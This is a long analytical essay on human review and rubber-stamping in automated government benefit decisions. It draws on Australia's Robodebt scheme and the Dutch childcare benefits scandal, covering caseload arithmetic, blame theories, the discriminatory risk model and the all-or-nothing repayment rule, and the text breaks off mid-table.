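# Caseload pressure and rubber-stamping in public-sector algorithmic scandals: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and similar cases

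## What officials were supposed to check, and why checking costs them

Governments pay benefits to millions of people and have to find incorrect payments. Several have used software for part of this work, to compare records, score claims or calculate debts. The role left to employees in catching the software's mistakes has ranged from large to none. In Australia and the Netherlands, the two best-documented cases of this kind, the mistakes went on for years.

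Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as the person's real income in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes this method, called income averaging, step by step. Someone who earned A$13,000 between July and December and then lost the job would seem to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, including those spent on benefits. In a class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia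 (No 2)* (2021), put these debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the national tax office (Belastingdienst) wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 of the parents' children from their homes. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the false accusations to a fraud-detection algorithm, but the size of the repayments came from the all-or-nothing rule, a reading of the law under which a small defect in a claim meant repaying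 the whole year's benefit.

The number of Dutch parents harmed is still in dispute. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 68,376 people had come forward by January 2024, and that 33,335 had been officially recognised as victims after a light check. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Because the figures come from different dates, subtracting 20,000 from 33,335 does not give a useful count of the real victims.

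### No check, an empty check and a real one

An automated determination is a finding about a person, such as a debt, fraud flag or risk score, that software produces by applying rules or a statistical model to data. The human check requires an official to examine that finding before it takes effect or when the person contests it. Usually this is the job of a frontline official, an employee or contractor who handles individual cases.

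Australia had a real check before Robodebt. The department already matched its records against tax data, but a mismatch only led an officer to open a file. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, describes the routine. The officer looked through the file and contacted the recipient to see if the gap had an easy explanation. If it had none, the officer used a legal power to require more specific payment information from the employer, and could still conclude that the recipient owed nothing.

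Robodebt's planners expected most cases to run online from start to finish, with as little staff involvement as possible, so a determination could take effect without any official looking at it. People could still object, and an official might then look at the case, but this check fails whenever the letter goes to an old address. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact.

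An empty check is harder to spot. An official has to approve a determination but lacks the time, information or authority to do anything else. They may have three minutes to review it, or see a fraud flag without the reasons for it, as Dutch reviewers did. They may also see that a debt is wrong but have no power to cancel it. The result is rubber-stamping, which means approving a determination without examining whether it is right.

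An empty check and a real one look identical on paper because both end in the same signature. The override rate, the share of automated determinations that officials change, doesn't reliably distinguish them either, since a low rate could also mean that the software is accurate. Engineers have long graded automation by degree, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A system with an empty check would rank near the middle by its official description but close to the top in practice. A government that responds to a scandal about missing checks by adding a reviewer may only have added an empty check.

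### The time budget

A high caseload alone can leave officials too little time for a meaningful check. A hypothetical office with fifty reviewers, each with six hours a day for cases, has 18,000 minutes of review time a day. That allows 30 minutes per case if 600 cases arrive each day, but only three if new software raises the number to 6,000.

If a proper check takes 45 minutes, enough to read the file, ring the person and write to the employer, the office can check 400 cases a day. That is 200 too few even at the lower volume of 600, and managers may never notice, because the office still sends out all 600 files. At 6,000 cases a day it can check one in fifteen, and checking them all would take 750 reviewers.

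Managers can spread the 18,000 minutes over every case, so that none gets a proper check, or use them to check 400 cases properly and decide openly what happens to the rest. Before Robodebt, Australian officers reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews over three financial years, and from September 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. At the hypothetical 45 minutes per case, one week's notices would have needed 15,000 hours of checking, or 500 full-time reviewers, and the government's forecast savings depended on not employing them.

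Political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of public work under this sort of pressure. Lipsky writes about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what each person gets. They are trained to respond to the individual, but their caseload (the number of cases they must handle in a given time) makes that impossible. In one court he mentions, an observer found that 72 per cent of cases took a minute or less. Officials cope by inventing routines, and Lipsky's central claim is that these routines effectively become the public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

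Lipsky lists rubber-stamping among the routines of officials. He means that an official accepts another public worker's judgment to avoid making an independent one. Accepting software output saves the official the same effort, and the supply of ready-made decisions becomes practically unlimited. Lipsky did not foresee this, because he thought people would always have to make these decisions. In his view, society was not prepared to leave them "to machines and programmed formats".

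On his account, officials check only the cases that their routines happen to single out, and they mass-process the rest. He also doubts that hiring solves much, because better-staffed services attract more demand, and a new caseworker takes over some files from colleagues without giving the average client any more time. Debt recovery is different because people don't seek out debt notices as they do medical care or legal aid. The agency creates the caseload itself, so senior officials who find that their reviewers have three minutes a case could send fewer notices.

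### What a check is worth to the person doing it

Some officials with time to check still don't. A simple condition, again only illustrative, helps to show why. An official checks when

p × d × B > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that checking reveals the error, B what catching it is worth to the official (praise, a clear conscience, trouble avoided), and c what the time costs them. B and c need a common unit, so call them points. Take p = 0.2, d = 0.5, B = 10 and c = 2. The left side comes to 1, the right side is 2, and the official approves the case unread although one output in five is wrong.

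| What changes | p × d × B | c | Does the official check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 | 2 | No |
| A looser target makes time cheaper | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Full information, so that every error shows | 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 2 | 2 | No, the two sides only balance |
| Full information that also halves the time | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Catching an error is worth 25 points | 0.2 × 0.5 × 25 = 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
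| Catching an error is worth nothing | 0 | 0.5 | No |

Better information alone is a weak remedy here. Even a reviewer who would spot every error gains nothing overall by looking, because the time it takes is worth as much to them as the errors they would catch. In practice, though, a reviewer who can see why the software flagged someone probably needs less time as well, which makes checking worthwhile.

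A volume target (a required number of cases, debts or savings for a person, a team or a whole programme) raises c and may also lower B. In the office with 6,000 cases a day, one proper check uses the time allotted to fifteen cases. Lipsky noticed that workers who finish early normally just get more work, so they have no reason to hurry, whereas workers with a quota can keep the time they save. Quick approval therefore gives officials under a quota more free time. The target may lower B because, if a team has to reach a savings figure, an official who catches errors and cancels debts moves the team further from it. Extra time then changes nothing, as in the last row of the table.

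The condition leaves out what the accused person stands to lose. If a wrong demand harms a parent by 1,000 points, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100 points to the parent and takes 2 points of the official's time. Anyone weighing both would check, but an official who considers only their own side would not, even if they are neither lazy nor callous. Conscience, which is part of B, does lead officials to give the parent's interest some weight, and Lipsky believes that people often enter this work with some commitment to service. He also describes how they then lower their expectations of themselves and their clients until the job becomes bearable.

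Lipsky would agree that officials don't multiply probabilities at their desks. In his view, heavy caseloads leave them unable even to consider whether looking for more information would be worth the effort. The condition describes which habits an office rewards better than it describes how officials think.

Officials act on what they believe p, the error rate, to be, and they may never learn the true rate. Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much over other evidence, sometimes even evidence in plain view. An official who thinks that one output in fifty is wrong, when the truth is one in five, puts the left side at 0.1 instead of 1. Automation bias therefore predicts too little checking even when there is time, and missed errors in the cases officials do open, but it predicts nothing about blame. Deference, which means accepting a determination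 or an instruction because of where it comes from, can have the same effect without any mistake about the odds, for instance when an official privately doubts a debt but passes it on because head office sent it.

Experience won't correct the belief either, because officials who don't check won't find the errors. Lipsky describes a similar loop among legal aid lawyers. They expect new clients to fit familiar types, ask the questions that suit those types, and so find that the clients fit.

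### Who takes the blame

Part of the value of catching an error is that the official avoids blame for it. How much this adds to B depends on who is blamed when a scheme fails, and the main theories disagree about that.

Elish expects blame to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technological system. One of her main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the water level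 in the steam generator, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the sequence began.

Her cases are accidents where an operator was present, so applying them to a benefits office takes some care. But an official who approves 150 fraud flags a day without seeing the reasons is in much the same position as those operators. An empty check is nearly ideal for an agency with something to hide, because it takes a few minutes a case and provides a named official to hold responsible. The theory is less informative about who checks, though it does imply that having a human in the process is no evidence that the check works.

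Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, has the opposite worry, that nobody will answer for anything. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) adds that people who do bear some responsibility are then less likely to see it, and others are less likely to hold them to it. This can weaken checking, because the reviewer can assume that the lawyers examined the method, the lawyers can assume that the policy staff did, and the policy staff can assume that the reviewer will catch any remaining errors. A leader may also "take responsibility" in public, usually with few consequences, and that often ends the search for anyone else responsible.

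Thompson does not think this excuses everybody. He holds people responsible for an outcome so far as their acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Those two excuses closely fit the empty check, since a reviewer without information acts in ignorance and one without authority acts under something like compulsion. Senior officials can less easily plead ignorance, because Thompson expects a competent official to anticipate common patterns of fault, even without foreseeing the particular mistake. Textbooks have described rubber-stamping under heavy caseloads since 1980. He proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job.

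Christopher Hood, who studies public administration, argues that officials arrange in advance where blame will fall. In *The Blame Game* (2010), he distinguishes presentational strategies, such as spin, from agency strategies, which concern who formally holds responsibility, and policy strategies, which concern the choice of policies and procedures. In a review, the political scientist Andrew Massey writes that devolved responsibility and numerical management measures give senior policy makers a veneer of deniability when their own decisions on budgets or training lead to disaster. Frontline workers expect the people above them to blame the individual.

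On that reasoning, officials will check when they would be personally blamed for an unchecked error, and otherwise will follow the procedure. Approving the software's output is safe because everyone does it, while an official who cancels a debt has made their own decision, which may turn out wrong. According to Massey, Hood sees some good in fear of blame because it also stops people from bending rules on safety and corruption. If an office required a written reason for each approval and had someone read a sample of them, the same fear could lead officials to check.

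These theories differ most clearly over a scheme with no human check. Elish's account needs an operator close to the failure. Without one, the blame must fall on the people who designed the scheme, be spread so thinly among them that no one is held responsible, as Thompson fears, or fall on the recipient for not answering the letter. Robodebt's designers had put the burden of proof on the recipient from the beginning.

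## The Netherlands, 2005–2019: fraud targets and reviewers without reasons

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of what working or studying parents spend on childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at up to 96 per cent for low-income families and 33.3 per cent for high-income families. Parents estimate their income and hours of care, and the tax office's benefits department pays them in advance on that basis. After the year ends, the department calculates the actual entitlement and reclaims any excess.

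Debts were therefore routine. Van Tuyll, a childcare director at the social affairs ministry, testified that misjudging childcare use by half an hour a day could cost a family €1,200 by the end of the year, and that 15 per cent of parents faced a large repayment even though they had met every condition. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the main official account of the affair, includes her testimony. For this report, a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, questioned ministers, top officials and other insiders under oath.

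The benefits law gave parents little protection if something went wrong. Van Nispen (2024), the MP who chaired a later inquiry, said the law had put the financial risks of a mass process on ordinary people. It also lacked a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when the result was cruel. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills and houses the highest administrative court, recommended such a clause in 2004. The cabinet refused, arguing that the department would have to run like a machine and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. MPs drafted an amendment to add the clause but never voted on it.

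### How a missing €100 became a debt of €10,000

Under the law, parents are expected to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. In 2009, while investigating agencies that offered "free" childcare, the department asked the government's lawyer if it could set the benefit at zero for parents who had paid nothing. He advised lowering the benefit after assessing each case. He also called the department's harsher reading arguable, provided parents could still show what costs they had borne.

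The department chose the harsher reading, left out the safeguard and did not ask ministers. It relied on the courts to confirm its view, and once they had, it applied the same all-or-nothing rule to defects in the paperwork, even a missing signature. In a 2011 case the court held that a document without an hourly price, the yearly hours and an end date did not count as a contract, so the parent had no entitlement at all. The committee could not tell from the documents which officials had chosen the harsher reading.

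Marseille, a law professor, gave the committee the example of a parent who receives €10,000 in benefit and cannot account for €100 of the contribution they owed, a tenth of the total. This implies a full contribution of €1,000 and a childcare bill of €11,000. How much the parent must repay depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Calculation | Parent repays |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the missing contribution | €1,000 − €900 | €100 |
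| Recalculate the benefit on the costs actually paid | €10,000 − (€10,000 × 10,900 ÷ 11,000) | €91 |
| Cut the benefit by the missing share of the contribution | 10% of €10,000 | €1,000 |
| All-or-nothing | the benefit falls to zero | €10,000 |

Ministers chose the second approach in October 2019. Marseille had suggested the third, and he was convinced that judges would have accepted it if the department had started that way.

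Poorer families had more to lose. A family on the 96 per cent rate had to contribute €500 to a €12,500 bill, so paying less than that put €12,000 at risk. The standard repayment plan spread a debt over 24 equal monthly payments, about €417 each for Marseille's parent. Parents could ask for a personal plan with instalments they could afford, and collection then normally stopped after two years. But the tax office refused this to anyone whose debt it blamed on "intent or gross negligence". If these parents fell behind, it could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

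### Enforcement that had to pay for itself

Dutch governments had promised a harder line on benefit fraud since 2010. In the spring of 2013, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The scheme did not involve childcare benefit. The gang had exploited the department's practice of paying first and checking later, which dated from the years before 2011, when its computer system could not support any other approach.

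Frans Weekers, the state secretary (a junior minister) responsible for the tax office, visited the department in June and told staff that he had had enough. Blankestijn, the department's director, testified that the message "felt really strong". Weekers also told parliament that stricter checks could affect honest people, for instance by delaying their payments.

The department then got €25 million a year for extra supervision, of which €16.5 million came from the social affairs ministry's childcare budget. Under what officials called a business case, the department had to recover the money every year by reducing mistaken benefit payments, and its managers worked to that target until 2019. Blankestijn testified that the money paid for about 100 full-time posts from April 2014 and that the contributing ministries expected to get it back.

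Amnesty International describes the target as seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the new detection methods. In the parliamentary record, Blankestijn gives a slightly different account. He says the savings came from ordinary supervision, including incorrect claims and claims by people living abroad, and that "fraud business case" was a very bad name for it. If he is right, nobody had to prove fraud to meet the target, and honest mistakes counted towards it as much as false addresses did.

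A total of €25 million a year across 100 posts is €250,000 per post. If the department booked a zeroed claim at its full value, an official could reach that sum with 25 cases like Marseille's. Under the rule ministers adopted in 2019, they would have needed about 2,750 corrections of €91. The all-or-nothing rule and the target would then have supported each other, though the committee did not trace how officials booked individual claims.

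The committee does document one direct effect on checking. In the last months of 2018, to meet the business case, the department assigned extra supervision work to staff who should have been handling parents' objections, the human check that parents had a right to request. On her second working day, Cleyndert, Blankestijn's successor, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

Weekers testified that he knew about the business case but did not know that managers steered by it. He agreed that it was a perverse incentive if they treated it as a target. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, called such hard targets unwise. An outside advisory committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner had already judged the arrangement a wholly improper incentive that had led to a form of moral corruption.

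### Treating an agency's customers as one suspect

In August 2013 the tax office's fraud managers set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team for catching people who organise fraud on behalf of others. In childcare, its targets were nurseries and agencies that place children with childminders. CAF investigated an agency and sent its advice to the benefits department, which decided what to do. CAF could not stop anyone's benefit itself, so on paper the department was a check on its suspicions.

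Until mid-2016 the department usually responded by announcing that benefit would stop on a future date for all of the agency's customers unless they proved they were entitled to it. Staff demanded large numbers of documents, examined them strictly and, under a 2013 decision by the department's managers, sent no reminders to parents who did not reply.

The best-documented investigation is CAF 11, which concerned the agency Dadim. It began with two tips from the municipal health service in 2011. CAF visited 16 childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 a team in the benefits department decided to stop the benefit of about 302 parents. The official who issued the order also worked for CAF, and so belonged to both the body giving the advice and the body meant to weigh it. The order form gave no adequate reason. CAF visited Dadim itself only in May, and after consulting the fraud investigators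 and prosecutors it concluded that the agency had committed no fraud. In almost every case, the department still confirmed the stop and demanded repayment for 2012, 2013 and 2014. The committee reconstructed most of this from internal files rather than from people's memories.

Managers knew that this approach would catch innocent people. When they evaluated CAF in February 2014, Blokpoel, then head of the tax office, said that its customer base was 80 per cent wrong and 20 per cent right. The Dutch word for "wrong" here, *fout*, can mean a mistake as well as a fraud, so the popular version, that officials assumed 80 per cent of the parents to be fraudsters, slightly overstates the record. The Tweede Kamer committee found no figures behind the ratio, and Blokpoel testified that it was an assumption he had offered as a warning. Applied to CAF 11, the ratio would have meant about 60 innocent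 families.

His superior, director-general Peter Veld, accepted the approach anyway. The managers decided to tell politicians about the 80/20 problem, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Veld testified that he had repeatedly told politicians that the good would suffer with the bad. Eric Wiebes, who succeeded Weekers in early 2014, could not remember hearing about the ratio.

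According to slides that officials probably showed Wiebes, 87 per cent of parents at De Parel, another suspect agency, turned out to have no entitlement, even after they had objected. This figure seems to support the assumption, but under the all-or-nothing rule "no entitlement" included parents who had paid most of their contribution or had a defective contract. The social affairs ministry was planning its own campaign against poor agencies at the time, and its officials already knew that 80 per cent of the files lacked timesheets. Anyone who checked almost any agency's records strictly enough would have found most of its customers "wrong".

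In February 2014 the managers also lowered the threshold for stopping benefits, from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Blankestijn explained that staff were under heavy pressure to tackle fraud and that he believed there was a lot of it.

### What the model scored and what the reviewer saw

The risk classification model dates from the same period. It used statistics to estimate how likely a new application or renewal for childcare benefit was to be incorrect. Amnesty International took most of its account of how the model worked from a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, which had investigated how the department used nationality.

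Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the department had classed as correct or incorrect. It learned to weigh several dozen indicators and could adjust itself over time without anyone reprogramming it. Each new application earned points for the indicators it met, and the total, its risk score, was higher the more it resembled past incorrect applications. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. The department suspended payment during the review.

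One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". To use invented numbers, suppose that the department could review every application scoring 60 or more, and that two families filed identical applications worth 55 points. If lacking Dutch citizenship added seven points, the foreign family would face suspension and an investigation while the Dutch family got its money. The data protection authority called the model's use of nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018 improper and discriminatory. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty's response is clearly the stronger argument, because the indicator affected the score whether or not the model could tell one foreign nationality from another.

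The reviewing official received the application but no explanation of its high score. They could ask the parent for more evidence or label the application fraudulent, but they could not judge whether the score made sense, for example by noticing that citizenship had been the deciding factor.

That left them with the parent's paperwork, and the law made a real check almost impossible. An official who looks for defects in a complicated file will often find one, and under the all-or-nothing rule a single defect could be enough to cancel the whole claim. A false alarm from the model could therefore end in a finding that was correct by the department's own rules. The official would have had no reason to doubt the model, since so many of the people it flagged did have something wrong with their papers. If the department then fed these outcomes back into the model as examples of incorrect applications,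 the model would have learned to flag people who make mistakes with forms. This last step is an inference, but it could happen with a self-learning model that trains on earlier decisions.

The reviewers' decisions then went to debt collection, where officials decided who had acted with "intent or gross negligence". Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. Because of the label, it refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal repayment plan, often without a second official checking the decision. A later sample suggested that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by current standards. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record a proper reason or explain it to the parent, so it does not prove that 94 per cent of the parents were blameless.

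A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 automatically, without any check, in order to clear 7,000 requests for personal plans quickly. Amnesty International treats this as established practice. The Tweede Kamer committee, however, received the memo only after its hearings and could not establish what had happened to the proposal, although there were signs that the department had used the €3,000 rule for a time.

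### Objections, a memo and the highest court

Parents who disputed a decision first had to object to the department itself. Its letters did not tell them which documents were missing or wrong, which left them little basis for an objection. The officials who handled objections were not independent enough of those who had made the first decision. In CAF 11, some objections went unhandled for two years while the department kept collecting repayments.

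The department's managers got a clear internal warning in March 2017. After the National Ombudsman announced an investigation into CAF 11 the previous November, they had asked Sandra Palmen, their new coordinator for legal and technical standards, to study the case. She spent four months on it. On 8 March, just before she finished, the Council of State ruled in favour of a CAF 11 parent, holding that the department had broken its own rules by stopping the benefit during the year.

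Palmen went further in her memo of 13 March. She wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly and advised it to uphold the complaint by the parents' lawyer, González Pérez, and offer compensation. She also asked how the managers could have opened an investigation without work instructions and stopped 300 people's benefits on the wrong legal ground.

The managers discussed the memo the next day, but, in Blankestijn's words, only in terms of "what does it say". They decided to look at the parents one by one, the opposite of what the memo advised. When González Pérez came to talk about a solution that spring, officials asked her for more documents. Palmen confirmed under oath that the aim of the meeting had been to see evidence.

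The memo went missing from the management team's archive. Blankestijn could not explain this, and he had also left the memo out of his notes to Wiebes about the Ombudsman's report. He said that the department was already doing what the Ombudsman wanted and that Palmen's advice was essentially the same. This is hard to accept, because the Ombudsman had recommended both an apology and a payment, and the department at first offered an apology to only some of the parents. In September 2017 Wiebes told parliament that there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic.

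The memo resurfaced on 4 June 2019, and the next morning it appeared in a set of factsheets for Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor. The following set no longer mentioned it, and the committee could not find out who was responsible. Parliament received a copy without the most damaging passages in October 2020. It got the full text only that December, after MPs had read parts of it aloud at a hearing. The documents and the sworn testimony agree on most of this, but it is still unclear why the memo kept disappearing.

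Parents could also go to court, but for years the courts applied the same rule. The benefits law requires a parent to repay the full amount the department reclaims. From 2011 the Council of State read this to mean that the department had no power to reclaim less, and it rejected appeals to proportionality, the general principle that a decision should not do harm out of proportion to its purpose. In June 2016 it stated that officials were not allowed to consider even the childcare costs a parent could prove they had paid.

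Even a minister deferred to these rulings. In December 2012 Weekers approved a plan to collect only the unpaid contributions from parents at the De Appelbloesem agency. Two days later the Council of State upheld a full reclaim in a related case, and within weeks his officials advised him to demand everything back. He agreed, and testified that he had not felt free to depart from the highest court's interpretation of the law.

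On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law did allow the department to award benefit for the part of the costs that a parent had paid, and that officials had to weigh the consequences for the family. It cited the severe effects on parents and critical reports by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council. Marseille thought the judges should have admitted that they had misread the childcare law all along, although he conceded that the repayment clause was strict. In his view, the department had discretion at the start but lost most of it through its own court victories. Zijlstra, the professor who analysed the case law for the committee, was less sure that the judges would have accepted a milder policy, and said this could only be a matter of speculation because the department had never really tried one.

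### Room to deviate and the fear of seeming soft

In the summer of 2014 frontline officials reported very large debts among parents who had missed part of their contribution. In September the department's managers decided that it could award benefit proportionally in such cases. Their superiors asked the social affairs ministry to change the rules, and Wiebes promised to call the minister there, Lodewijk Asscher, if its officials refused. They refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, who had forgotten about the matter, and Asscher never received the proposal. The managers reaffirmed their decision in February. The committee could not find out what became of that decision, and parents went on losing the whole benefit.

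Frontline officials who wanted to be lenient faced a law without a hardship clause and court rulings against leniency. Management had made a decision in their favour, but it was apparently never applied in their work. Even so, the Tweede Kamer committee concluded that the department itself had chosen the strict line in 2009, and that ministers and senior officials could have changed the rules at any time before December 2019.

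The evidence that officials feared looking soft is more mixed. Several top officials testified that the all-or-nothing rule had troubled them, and Blokpoel spoke of a lot of "stomach ache" about it. Very little of this appears in the documents they sent to ministers, and both Wiebes and Asscher said they never felt anyone was sounding an alarm. One note from November 2014 does suggest a fear of looking soft. The department had decided not to reopen benefits for De Parel parents that it had already made final, and officials warned Wiebes in the note that people might ask why it had not reclaimed everything it could. He read this as a warning that "they are actually too soft". The officials were preparing to defend their leniency, although nobody was questioning their harshness at the time. The note also mentioned that full reclaims could cause parents serious financial problems.

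There is less evidence about the mood among frontline staff, because the committee's brief excluded junior officials. The committee had CAF's weekly reports, which contained the phrase "licence to disturb" and were written on the assumption that parents were unlikely to be honest. It also had managers' testimony about pressure, and Rutte's admission that his own emphasis on fraud may have made staff feel that they could cross a line. This evidence doesn't show how many files an official had to handle in a day, or how many officials would have decided differently if they had been free to.

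Parliament later set up a broader inquiry into fraud policy, which worked from documents, private interviews and 40 public hearings. Its report, the House of Representatives' (Tweede Kamer) *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and the Law"), covers social security as well as childcare benefit. It makes the earlier committee's point about incentives more strongly, finding that budget cuts led agencies to use business cases and that the proceeds encouraged them to look for more fraud "even where none existed". It also spreads responsibility more widely, because the law had erased the difference between a mistake and fraud, the courts knew how devastating the results were, and MPs and journalists had pushed for toughness.

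The 2024 inquiry also had a wider brief on data. It found that government bodies had shared unsubstantiated risk scores and unlawfully processed data with one another, which made the harm worse. The 2020 committee had left risk profiles and blacklists aside, so its report does not independently confirm these findings. The two reports come closer to independent confirmation on the business cases, although the 2024 inquiry started from the 2020 committee's findings.

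### The model's share of the harm

Much of the harm in the affair can't be attributed to the algorithm that press reports often blame. The department adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, about four years before it introduced the model. The Appelbloesem reclaims started in June 2013 but came out of an investigation already under way in 2009. The CAF 11 parents came under suspicion because of tips about their agency, and an official ordered the stop. Without the model, these families would have faced much the same demands.

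For parents outside the group investigations, the model could determine whether they came under scrutiny at all. It made scrutiny more likely for people without Dutch citizenship, and suspending payments harmed parents even if the official later found nothing wrong. That harm is attributable to the model and the people who chose its indicators. But with the same model and a proportional repayment rule, Marseille's parent would have waited for the money and repaid only €91.

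Neither the 2020 committee nor Amnesty tried to determine how much of the harm each of these causes produced. Amnesty describes the model as "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. Discrimination also occurred outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials searched the database by hand and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

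The causes also overlapped, because in February 2014 the tax office's fraud managers decided to use CAF's files to supplement risk selection, which picked people for checks by their characteristics. If those files reached the model, unproven suspicion about one agency's customers would have raised the scores of other parents who resembled them, and the officials reviewing those other parents' applications would not have known why.

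## Australia, 2015–2016: how Robodebt removed the officer's inquiry

Australian planners wanted officials to open as few files as possible, whereas in the Netherlands an official still opened the application of every family that the model scored as high-risk. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service and pursued overpayments, designed Robodebt. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, knew early on that the design had a legal problem.

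### The old inquiry

Australian social security agencies had used income averaging for more than 30 years before Robodebt, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, as a fallback when an officer had investigated fully and still could not establish what someone earned in each fortnight. Officers needed fortnightly figures because the law sets income support by the fortnight. In these cases, the recipient usually agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

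The anti-corruption commission believes this use of averages rarely produced a wrong debt and that few people, if any, complained. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the debts were right, but an officer had at least looked for better evidence before using an average.

These investigations were slow. In November 2014 Jan Bailey, who managed the department's payment integrity branch, told her superiors that data-matching had flagged 260,000 people for the 2013–14 financial year and that staff could review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases. A draft of the Robodebt proposal called the rest "a pool of residual work".

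The Royal Commission thought the planners had misread this pool of cases. A discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the 20,000 or so suspicious files that officers selected each year probably already accounted for most of the recoverable money. On this view, reviewing the remaining cases would recover the least and carry the greatest risk of accusing people who owed nothing.

### Five changes

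In its overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the Royal Commission lists five differences between the old practice and Robodebt.

| | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax data | A reason to open an inquiry | Enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it |
| Burden of proof | The officer gathered evidence that a debt existed | The recipient had to disprove the figure or receive a debt, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty |
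| Averaging | Limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic whenever the recipient gave no other information that the department accepted |
| Staff | An officer in every review | As few as possible, with most cases online from start to finish |
| Period | One year at a time | Several years at once, going back about five |

The second change did the most to remove the human check. An officer who wanted to know what someone had earned in March 2011 could order the employer to supply the figures, but a recipient could only ask for them. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Some recipients had left on bad terms or did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. Few had reason to keep old payslips, since the department's own website had told people to keep them for only six months.

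Checking therefore passed from trained officials with legal powers to people who had neither, and who might not know that a check was under way. This saved officers' time but did not reduce the work. The letters told people "You need to tell us", although the department had not issued them under any legal provision that required an answer. The Royal Commission also found no sign that officials had considered the legal grounds for the penalty, which required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

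### A false debt, step by step

Suppose a single person without children earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses the job. They spend the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, and truthfully report no earnings. Their employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work.

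In late 2016 Newstart paid such a person A$528.70 a fortnight before supplements. They could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any of it. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. With an imaginary income of A$1,000, the sum for each fortnight goes like this:

- income between A$104 and A$254: 150 × 0.50 = A$75.00
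- income above A$254: 746 × 0.60 = A$447.60
- total reduction: A$522.60, leaving an entitlement of A$6.10

Over 13 fortnights on benefit, the false debt comes to 13 × A$522.60 = A$6,793.80. The 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to A$7,473.18. The department would be asking for more than the A$6,873.10 in basic payments the person had received, even though they owed nothing.

Averaging does not always produce a false debt. Comparing this person with two others shows what the software could and could not detect. All three told the department they had no income while on benefit, but only the first person was telling the truth.

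| What really happened | Tax data for the year | Real overpayment | Averaged debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then spent 13 on benefit | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$6,793.80 |
| Earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hid it during 13 on benefit | A$26,000 | A$6,793.80 | A$6,793.80 |
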